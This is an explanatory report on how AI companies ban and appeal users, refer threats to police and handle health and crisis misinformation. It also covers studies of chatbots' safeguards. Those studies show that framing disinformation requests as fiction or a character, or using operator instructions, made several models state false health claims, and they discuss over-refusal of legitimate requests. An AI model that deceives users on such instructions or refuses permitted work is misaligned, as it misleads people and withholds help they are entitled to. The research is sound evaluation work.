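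Anthropic's usage policy also now requires less evidence for sanctions. The April 2026 version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), provided for sanctions if the company learned that a user had violated the rules. The current version requires only that Anthropic "suspect that you may have violated" them. The new wording may only describe existing practice, since automated detection always involves some doubt. But it makes appeals more important, because a user can now lose access on suspicion.

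### How many bans Anthropic reverses

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It reported 11.4 million bans for the next half-year, nearly eight times as many. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published numbers.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
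| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026, but the share of all bans that were wrong was probably lower. There were only three or four appeals for every 100 bans, and people who believe they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. A spammer with 1,000 automated accounts may not appeal at all.

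The 0.37 per cent in the last row is probably too low. Some innocent users never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or because switching to another chatbot is quicker. Reviewers may also reject appeals they should accept. Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, and close to 42,000 if no unappealed bans were wrong.

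Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff review a random sample of bans again, including bans that were never appealed. A few thousand cases would give a reasonably precise estimate. The sample would also show which rules produce the most mistakes.

The share of successful appeals tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse decisions, or the kinds of ban may have changed. The figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The bans and appeals counted in each period also don't match exactly, since a user banned in December may appeal in January.

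Anthropic published the totals without explaining the rise. More users would lead to more bans, but so would one large operation against automated or resold accounts. The totals include bans for violating the company's usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions, so someone who connects from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can appear in the same total as someone who tried to build a weapon. The totals count accounts rather than people, and one reseller may control thousands of accounts.

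For the same reason, the figures don't show how often Anthropic bans people over false health claims. It could have banned many thousands of accounts for this or almost none.

OpenAI also lets users appeal, by email or through its support service, and promises to reverse the sanction if the appeal succeeds. It says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons for a decision, and users who aren't told which rule they broke will find it hard to contest the decision. OpenAI also warns that it can act against people who misuse the complaints process, such as by filing plainly unfounded notices.

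### Looser filters for verified professionals

Account history can also work in a user's favour. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not prove a violation. A security engineer testing her employer's network may trigger the cybersecurity filters repeatedly while doing only what the policy permits, and she would soon lose her account if every block counted against her.

Users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program if they meet the criteria. Verification gives the provider information about the user that is unavailable to a filter that processes only the text. It can't guarantee good conduct, since a qualified chemist can misuse an answer as easily as an amateur, and perhaps more effectively.

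OpenAI also makes exceptions for specific partners, based on who the partner is, what they propose to do, which safeguards they have and how they will comply. Each exception applies only to that partner and that use, and OpenAI may require written terms. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and the remaining safeguards are adequate.

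Misinformation researchers face a greater risk of sanctions under the standard rules. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards without prior authorisation. An academic who tested how easily users can get a chatbot to write false vaccine posts would risk a sanction under either policy. She could ask for permission, but the company would then know about the test beforehand and could decide who gets to run it. A verification programme for misinformation researchers, with published criteria, would reduce that risk.

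### China's numerical limits on refusals

China has set figures for how often generative AI models should refuse, whereas American providers decide this for themselves. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services offered to the public, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it.

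The standard requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to induce "illegal and unhealthy information". It also states that "all other questions shall be answered", so over-refusal breaches the standard.

The tests use two collections of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Each test puts 300 questions from one collection to the service. To pass, the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions (285 of 300) and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones (15 of 300).

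These thresholds are less exact than they look. A service that would refuse 93 per cent of all forbidden questions has about a one-in-ten chance of passing a test of 300 chosen at random. The difficulty of the questions matters even more. Most models would refuse a crude request for propaganda, but fewer would refuse one disguised as a scene from a novel.

The standard also requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's output to contain none of 31 listed safety risks. This applies to the original output, before any further processing, so a filter could still remove some of the remaining 10 per cent before users see it.

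There is no such number for accuracy, but providers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. That would help the parent who asks whether the measles vaccine causes infertility, since the scientific answer is well established. It would help little with the dam rumour, because there may be no established view an hour after the rumour began. It could also count against a scientist who is right before her colleagues agree.

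The February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds told providers to suspend service, or take a similar measure, when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. This gives users a rule they can understand, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not. But a fixed count ignores severity, and it would quickly get the vaccine researcher suspended if a filter misread her questions.

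The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. Providers still have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

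### Sanctions for false claims and organised campaigns

Someone who asks a chatbot for one false post about a vaccine will probably get a refusal or an accurate alternative, not a sanction. Even where a policy forbids the post, as Anthropic's does, a single request is weak evidence that the user means harm, and one post usually reaches few people. The best-documented sanctions at the two companies are for other matters, such as child abuse and violence.

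With organised campaigns, the provider can act on how people behave, whatever they claim. Anthropic's current policy has a separate section on deceptive campaigns, which forbids networks of fake accounts, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence public opinion, and groups of websites that pose as independent but come from one source. It also forbids planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to draw on. A supplement company that paid for 50 supposedly independent health blogs would break these rules even if some of the articles were true.

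Influence campaigns can lead to bans and a public report. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, a 2025 threat report that Anthropic lists alongside its ban figures, describes a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

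Any single comment might have looked like ordinary political writing, so a provider has to compare many requests to see the coordination. This case concerned politics, but the same method should work on a coordinated campaign about vaccines.

A provider can ban the accounts behind a propaganda campaign, but the campaign's personas remain on social networks, where only the platforms can remove them. A public report on the campaign's methods helps the platforms look for those personas, but other propagandists can learn from it what to avoid. Banned users can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer without an account.

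Emergencies leave less time for warnings and appeals. If a user posts false alarms about a dam bursting, a ban a week later will be too late to help people who have already fled their homes. A 24-hour suspension could cover the most dangerous period without permanently punishing someone who panicked. But suspending a resident for repeatedly asking whether the dam had burst would be harmful, so the provider would need to distinguish repeated questions from repeated attempts to write alarms.

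## When a company tells the police, parents or a trusted contact

Banning a user does not protect the people he has threatened. Someone who tells a chatbot that he plans to attack a school can still do so after the company closes his account. In such cases the company may make a referral, which means escalating the case to an outsider who may be able to help, such as the police, a parent or a friend.

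### Referrals and legal demands

A company makes a referral on its own initiative, while a legal demand comes from the police or a court, usually because they already suspect somebody. The company then decides whether the demand is valid. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests.

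Chats can also become evidence long after the event, even if nobody at the company noticed them when the user typed them. According to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), South Korean police investigating a series of drug killings treated a suspect's questions to ChatGPT about mixing drugs with alcohol as an important sign of intent.

Anthropic has different rules for answering government requests and for making referrals. Dellinger (2026) explains in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* that the company answers government requests only when they come with valid legal process or in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Referrals fall under its privacy policy, which Constantin (2026) quotes in *You are never truly anonymous* as allowing disclosure to law enforcement where this is "reasonably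 necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording permits a referral but doesn't specify when Anthropic will make one.

### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

OpenAI published its procedure for violence in April 2026. After the usual automated flag and human review, a case can go through two more stages:

1. If there are signs of potentially serious harm in the real world, a more detailed investigation assesses the overall risk using structured criteria. Only a small share of cases get this far.
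2. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The risk has to be both imminent and credible. A man's detailed description of how he will kill his brother when their father dies may be credible, but it is not imminent. A threat to destroy the moon tonight fails the test because it is not credible.

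A user does not have to name a target, a weapon and a time for OpenAI to contact the police. OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible because people may leave such details out of a chat and still be dangerous. It has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight a reviewer gives to details such as a recent gun purchase. Most bans for violence do not lead to a call to the police.

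### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

When users are a danger mainly to themselves, a relative may be able to help them more than the police could. In autumn 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but in rare cases, when the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify them by email, text message and push notification. It shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

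Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but only if their accounts are linked, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. In October the company was still working on an alert for temporary suspensions. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that parents still face limits on monitoring after the August launch of a separate ChatGPT experience for users aged 13 to 17.

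OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon add a trusted contact feature for adults. A user would choose someone in advance to receive a notification when the user may need support. This raises fewer privacy problems than a call to the police because the user has agreed to it and picked the recipient. It would do little to stop a user who plans to hurt someone, since that user is unlikely to choose a contact who would intervene.

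### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and died by suicide.

The Wall Street Journal revealed after the attack that OpenAI's automated tools had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, in June 2025, for graphic descriptions of gun violence (summarised in Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*). Several reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the local authorities. The leaders decided against it, and the company closed the account. OpenAI later admitted that she had opened another one and gone on using ChatGPT.

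OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In late April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police to the banned account.

The lawsuits came in several waves:

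- In April, families of the victims brought seven suits.
- On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports.
- On 21 September, the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman. It wants damages to help pay for a new school, mental health care and other costs, and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

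The province says "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026). The province also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, traces that allegation to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

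Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the account, banned it and did not call the police. It is much less certain that a call would have saved anyone. If officers had visited in June 2025, they might have removed guns from the house, or they might have found no grounds to act. That depends partly on what she wrote, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

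OpenAI published its referral procedure four days after Altman's apology. The procedure does not mention Tumbler Ridge, but two parts address what went wrong there. It refers to a credible and imminent risk, which is broader than credible and imminent planning because a person can be dangerous without writing out a plan. It also commits OpenAI to banning a violent user's other accounts and trying to stop the user from opening new ones.

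### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It disclosed the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots.

The figure is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, or give the number of arrests or charges or an earlier quarter's figure for comparison. Referrals probably increased after Tumbler Ridge, but the company has not published the numbers needed to confirm this.

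OpenAI supported its claim of a positive effect by linking to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil is accused of having told ChatGPT, in chats spread across two months, that he meant to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

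Counting back 54 days puts his detention in June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The referral may still have saved a child's life, but an arrest is weak evidence that a plot was real, and this case has not established that there was one.

In the same announcement, OpenAI set new limits on what ChatGPT writes about violence. For users of any age, it will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the detail is available online. It will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. Teenagers will also get no practical information about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks innocent. OpenAI will apply the limits on past attacks whatever the user's reason for asking, which will inconvenience some historians and students.

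OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the share that turned out to be mistaken.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic's transparency page has no count of voluntary police referrals, so most of what the public knows comes from police records and the press. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reviewed records showing that Anthropic reported threats against its staff to the city's police at least nine times in 2026. According to Focal News' summary of the findings, *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), five of the threats came through Claude or the customer support chat, and each time Anthropic gave the police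 identifying information such as names, email addresses, phone numbers or billing addresses.

The table shows three of those five cases, together with one from Florida and one from South Korea.

| 2026 | What the user wrote | What Anthropic did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, said he would come to the office with his pistol | Reported him after a background check found a history of violence | He kept his account and said Anthropic was right to report him |
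| July | A user threatened to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Reported it the next day, though its own analyst did not find the threat credible | No known arrest |
| August | A man said he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | Reported it and banned the account | He said he was joking, and had not been arrested by 4 September |
| September | A woman said she would "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun | Human reviewers reported her after an automated flag | Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge |
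| November | A South Korean man threatened to blow up the headquarters | Passed his message and details to the FBI | Police found no explosives and closed the case |

In the South Korean case, a man in his forties wrote an angry message to Claude on 24 November. The FBI contacted the South Korean police, who traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They visited his home on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby. He told them he had been annoyed by Claude's answers and was joking. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP news agency report carried by New Vision, also describes the threat as apparently made in jest.

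Some reports were slow for an emergency. The July report reached the police after the afternoon of the supposed bombing. In August, the man wrote on a Friday and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic said that its safeguards had worked as intended. The employee who spoke to the police said that he was not worried for his own safety but that the company wanted the incident on record.

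Anthropic also monitors people who threaten it. It told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect. This may help it notice when an angry customer is becoming dangerous. But it also makes the company both the possible victim and the first judge of the threat, which is a reason for someone independent to check its decisions.

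### Child-abuse reports and what the law requires

Companies have far less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US federal law requires a provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to search for such material.

| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
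|---|---|---|
| Reports to the national centre | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Found by hash matching | Not given | 12,614 |
| Found by a classifier for new material | Not given | 2,018 |
| Grooming, trafficking and similar | Not given | 193 |

OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The totals depend on how many users each company has, how many images those users upload and how thoroughly the company looks for abuse, as well as how likely users are to break the law.

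OpenAI made an average of about 63,000 child-abuse reports per quarter over the half-year, roughly 300 for every police referral it announced for July to September. Much of the difference comes from the kind of judgement involved. A reviewer assessing a threat has to predict what a stranger will do, whereas 84 per cent of Anthropic's child-abuse reports come from hash matching, which detects images that someone has already established are illegal.

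US federal law mostly permits, rather than requires, companies to report threats of violence. Communications services may disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material for users, to tell the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty extends to private chats. Anthropic treats only certain features of Claude.ai as covered by the Act.

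The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want American courts to hold OpenAI responsible for staying silent. A partial precedent is the 1976 Tarasoff case, in which California's supreme court ruled that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens. But a therapist has training and knows the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI may know only an email address and some messages.

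### Should companies have a duty to report threats?

The argument for a duty runs as follows:

1. The company can see the danger, because the user has described it in a chat.
2. The company can judge the danger well enough to know when to act.
3. A report does more good than harm.
4. Anyone who can prevent serious violence at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
5. The company therefore ought to report the threat.

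Few people would reject the fourth premise, so the dispute is mainly about the first three.

An AI company can see what some attackers write. OpenAI staff, for example, read Van Rootselaar's messages. But many attackers will never mention their plans to a chatbot, and others will use a model on their own computer or a business service that keeps no records. A duty can apply only to what the company learns, so these gaps limit how many attacks it could prevent, but they don't refute the argument for it.

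The second premise is weaker. Because real attackers are so rare, even an accurate filter will mostly flag people who are joking, angry or writing fiction. Human review helps, but reviewers at OpenAI disagreed with their leaders about a user who later killed, and Anthropic reported a bomb threat that its own analyst doubted. It is also hard to estimate an error rate from the public cases, because when the police visit a man and nothing happens afterwards, we can't tell whether he was harmless or the visit stopped him.

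Supporters of a duty can reply that the company does not have to be certain, since the police can check whether a suspect owns a gun. A rough calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let p be the chance that a reported user would otherwise attack, q the chance that a report prevents the attack, B the harm of an attack and C the harm of making a report. Reporting is worthwhile when

p × q × B > C

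Suppose, hypothetically, that reporting a real attacker prevents the attack one time in five, and that an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless police visit. Reporting would then be worthwhile if more than one reported user in 2,000 was a real attacker, so a company should report many people who turn out to be harmless.

The result depends heavily on C, which brings in the third premise. A police visit may be only embarrassing, but it can end in a shooting if armed officers confront someone in a mental health crisis. The Brazilian farmer lost 54 days of freedom before any court had found him guilty. The woman in Florida could face up to 15 years in prison. She told investigators that she used AI like a "diary", and a message she meant as a private outburst may become evidence of a crime. If she did have a new gun and meant what she wrote, her arrest may have prevented a shooting.

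Reporting can also harm people who are never reported. A man with frightening thoughts about hurting his family might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor, and the chatbot could encourage him to get help. If he has read about police raids, he may say nothing. If this effect made each report 50 times as harmful as in the example, the company would need one real attacker among every 40 people it reported. There is little evidence of how large the effect is, so companies have good reason to study it before they report more people.

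Incomplete reports make it harder for police to judge a threat. In the August case, Anthropic named the user but refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy. The Brazilian lawyer complained that investigators saw only half of the conversation. Withholding the rest protects some of the user's privacy but may hide context showing that the threat was a joke.

The argument therefore supports a narrow duty to report better than a broad one. When a user makes a specific and believable threat against other people, and a trained person has read the surrounding conversation, the company should tell the police quickly and give them enough of the exchange to assess the threat. If a law punished companies for every missed attack but never for a needless report, their safest course would be to report almost everyone.

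### Why misinformation almost never leads to a referral

A false post about the measles vaccine could contribute to a child's death, but it would not meet OpenAI's standard for calling the police because no particular person is in imminent danger. The harm would come months later, through the decisions of parents who read the post. Much health misinformation is also lawful, so the police would usually have no crime to investigate. Reporting a frightened mother who believes the claim would be especially harmful, because it would teach her to hide her doubts from anyone who might correct them.

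A false claim may occasionally be part of a crime. A supplement seller who invents a cure, for example, may be committing fraud. If investigators later demanded his chats, the company would be responding to a legal demand rather than referring him to the police.

False emergency messages come closest to the threshold for telling the police. Suppose a user writes that he will send a fake evacuation order to everyone below the dam tonight because he wants people to crash on the only road out. A reviewer could treat this like any other threat of violence, because the false message is his means of hurting people. Someone who only asks for a dramatic post saying that the dam has burst has not shown that intent. Refusing the request and pointing the user to the emergency services would help the town more than a report that reaches the police days later.

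## How well products withhold false health and crisis claims

False claims about vaccines or dams rarely lead to a ban or a call to the police, so most of the protection has to come from what the product writes. Researchers test this in three ways. They ask the product to write a false claim, as in the request for a persuasive post about the measles vaccine. They ask in good faith whether a claim is true, as the parent does. Or they ask a question that assumes the claim is true, such as how soon after the vaccine infertility begins, and check whether the answer challenges the claim.

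A product can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Declining to write the persuasive post only requires recognising the type of request. Helping the parent requires the right facts, and challenging a planted claim requires detecting an error that nobody asked about. A model that refused every request would never write the post, but it would also never help the parent.

### Writing false health claims on request

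In a 2023 test published in the *BMJ* in 2024, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Claude 2 refused all 130 requests, while ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 together refused only 7 of 150. Microsoft's Copilot refused at first but complied when the researchers tested it again 12 weeks later, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*.

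An operator can also instruct a model to mislead its users about health. In a 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi, Menz and colleagues used the developer interfaces of five models to instruct them to answer health questions falsely, then asked each model 20 questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers to all 20, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave false answers to 8. Users of such a chatbot would have no way to see the operator's instructions. The providers have since replaced all five models.

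Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) revisited the *BMJ* test with six consumer products in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In late November 2025 they sent each product 90 prompts on six false claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. A third of the prompts were direct requests, and the rest involved a character or a fictional setting. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

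| Product (model) | Direct requests | With a character | With a fictional setting | All 90 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% | 64% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% | 73% |

Gemini did as well as Claude on direct requests, but Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's protection depended mainly on how a request was phrased, not on its substance.

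ChatGPT wrote no disinformation, while Copilot wrote it in 60 of 90 cases. Both products run on OpenAI models, though the versions differed slightly, so some of the difference probably comes from the instructions and filters that each company puts around the model.

The results for fiction are harder to interpret. The novelist's scene is a legitimate request, but it would count as disinformation under the researchers' definition unless it included a correction. Some of the zeros for ChatGPT and Claude may therefore reflect over-refusal. The study included no permitted requests for comparison, so its results can't show whether they do.

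A clean result on 90 prompts also does not rule out occasional failures. A product that failed 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 90 about once in 15 attempts. The claims were old, and developers have had years to prepare for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. Copilot's change within 12 weeks in 2023 shows that such results can quickly become outdated.

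Users who persist get more false health claims from these products. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026 but based on older models, reports a test of 50 requests for medical disinformation over four rounds of attack. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly all of the disinformation requested. The most resistant model, an OpenAI model in Copilot, refused 15 of the 50 requests.

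### Repeating a claim, or accepting a planted one

Chatbots are fairly reliable on ordinary vaccine questions. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions from a government information site. Gemini answered 98 per cent correctly and ChatGPT 86 per cent, with Copilot and DeepSeek in between.

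That nearly reverses the ranking for false posts, where ChatGPT wrote none and Gemini wrote 58. Evidently, answering vaccine questions accurately and refusing to write falsehoods about vaccines don't always go together. Multiple-choice questions are easier than the parent's question, though, because the correct answer is among the options.

Models have more trouble with claims planted in a text. Omar, Sorin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 on 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. (The authors' own institution gives smaller totals, nine models and over a million prompts, in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.) The researchers used three kinds of text:

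- real hospital discharge notes, into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation
- 140 health myths from online forums
- 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written and checked

The researchers asked each model to identify any incorrect or invented medical information. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that the models still accepted nearly a third of the false claims, and close to half of those in discharge notes. One note included advice that patients with a bleeding oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The models accepted false claims in forum posts much less often, so clinical language seems to make a model more likely to accept a false claim.

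The researchers also presented the same claims with ten kinds of faulty argument. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt appealed to popularity, perhaps because "everyone says so" is a familiar sign of a rumour. Acceptance rose when the prompt appealed to authority. A parent who writes "the other mothers say the vaccine causes infertility" may therefore get a better answer than one who writes "a doctor told me".

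Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45 per cent on average, while those with over 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent. An operator that picks a small model to save money may be taking on more of this risk. One model appeared to accept almost no false claims only because it declined to answer in the format the test required, and it did not correct the claims either.

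### Wars, attacks and breaking news

Most of the documented errors in emergencies involve Grok, partly because people question it publicly on the social network X, where anyone can see its mistakes. Errors that other chatbots make in private conversations are harder to find.

Researchers at the Atlantic Council analysed over 100,000 posts in which users tagged Grok during the first three days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, according to NPR (2025). Their report, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The man who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok, whose answer contradicted him. Across the sample, however, Grok's answers contradicted one another, though they were more consistent when it drew on X's crowdsourced fact-checks.

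After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok described genuine footage of a man confronting an attacker as an old video of someone climbing a palm tree. It also misidentified a picture of the man, Ahmed, as one of an Israeli hostage, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*.

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Grok again gave wrong dates and places for footage. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) found that its answers changed with the wording and even the language of the question. ASL19's follow-up, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), is less negative. It examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh and found that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers.

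From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models on new rumours. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to the models just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok and one Gemini model described a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT and Grok both wrongly located a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

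Of the 39 errors, 33 came before the fact-check appeared and six came after. Several models corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's article, so quick fact-checking appears to help. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said it retested the claims on the Gemini website and the product consistently debunked them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have responded when the rumours were new. OpenAI's other objection, that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves, is stronger because a model can't judge a picture it hasn't seen.

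### Why chatbots get emergencies wrong

Models are trained on data that ends months before people use them. When American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it within hours. ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that it hadn't happened, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not make that mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

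Wired blamed ChatGPT's training data, which for that version ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Two days after the raid, its staff asked ChatGPT the same question and received the correct answer, because this time it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center therefore suspects that the earlier answer was wrong because the automated system that decides when a question needs a search didn't run one. Searches cost money and slow the answer.

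A filter can make this worse. Perplexity said its system had flagged Wired's question as likely fraud, and the Tow Center suggests that the product then used less computing power to answer it. If so, a false positive led the product to give a confident answer from old data instead of a block, which the user would have noticed.

Searching helps only if the results are good. After the Bondi attack, Grok credited the rescue to an Edward Crabtree. According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, the name came from The Daily, a site registered on the day of the shooting and apparently filled with AI-generated content. In the first hours of an emergency, there may be few accurate articles to counter a fabricated one. Earlier research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also produced *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), showed that propagandists can exploit such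 gaps.

Companies have also made chatbots more willing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared ten products in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

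The headline reports that falsehoods doubled, but corrections also increased. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, of which 14 became corrections and 17 became falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) similarly concludes that web access and fewer refusals made the products more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more misinformation.

### How far to trust the NewsGuard audits

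In its regular audits, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from the news and tests every chatbot on each one with a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request to write something false. Its headline rate combines all three, so a parent can't tell from it how often a neutral question gets a false answer.

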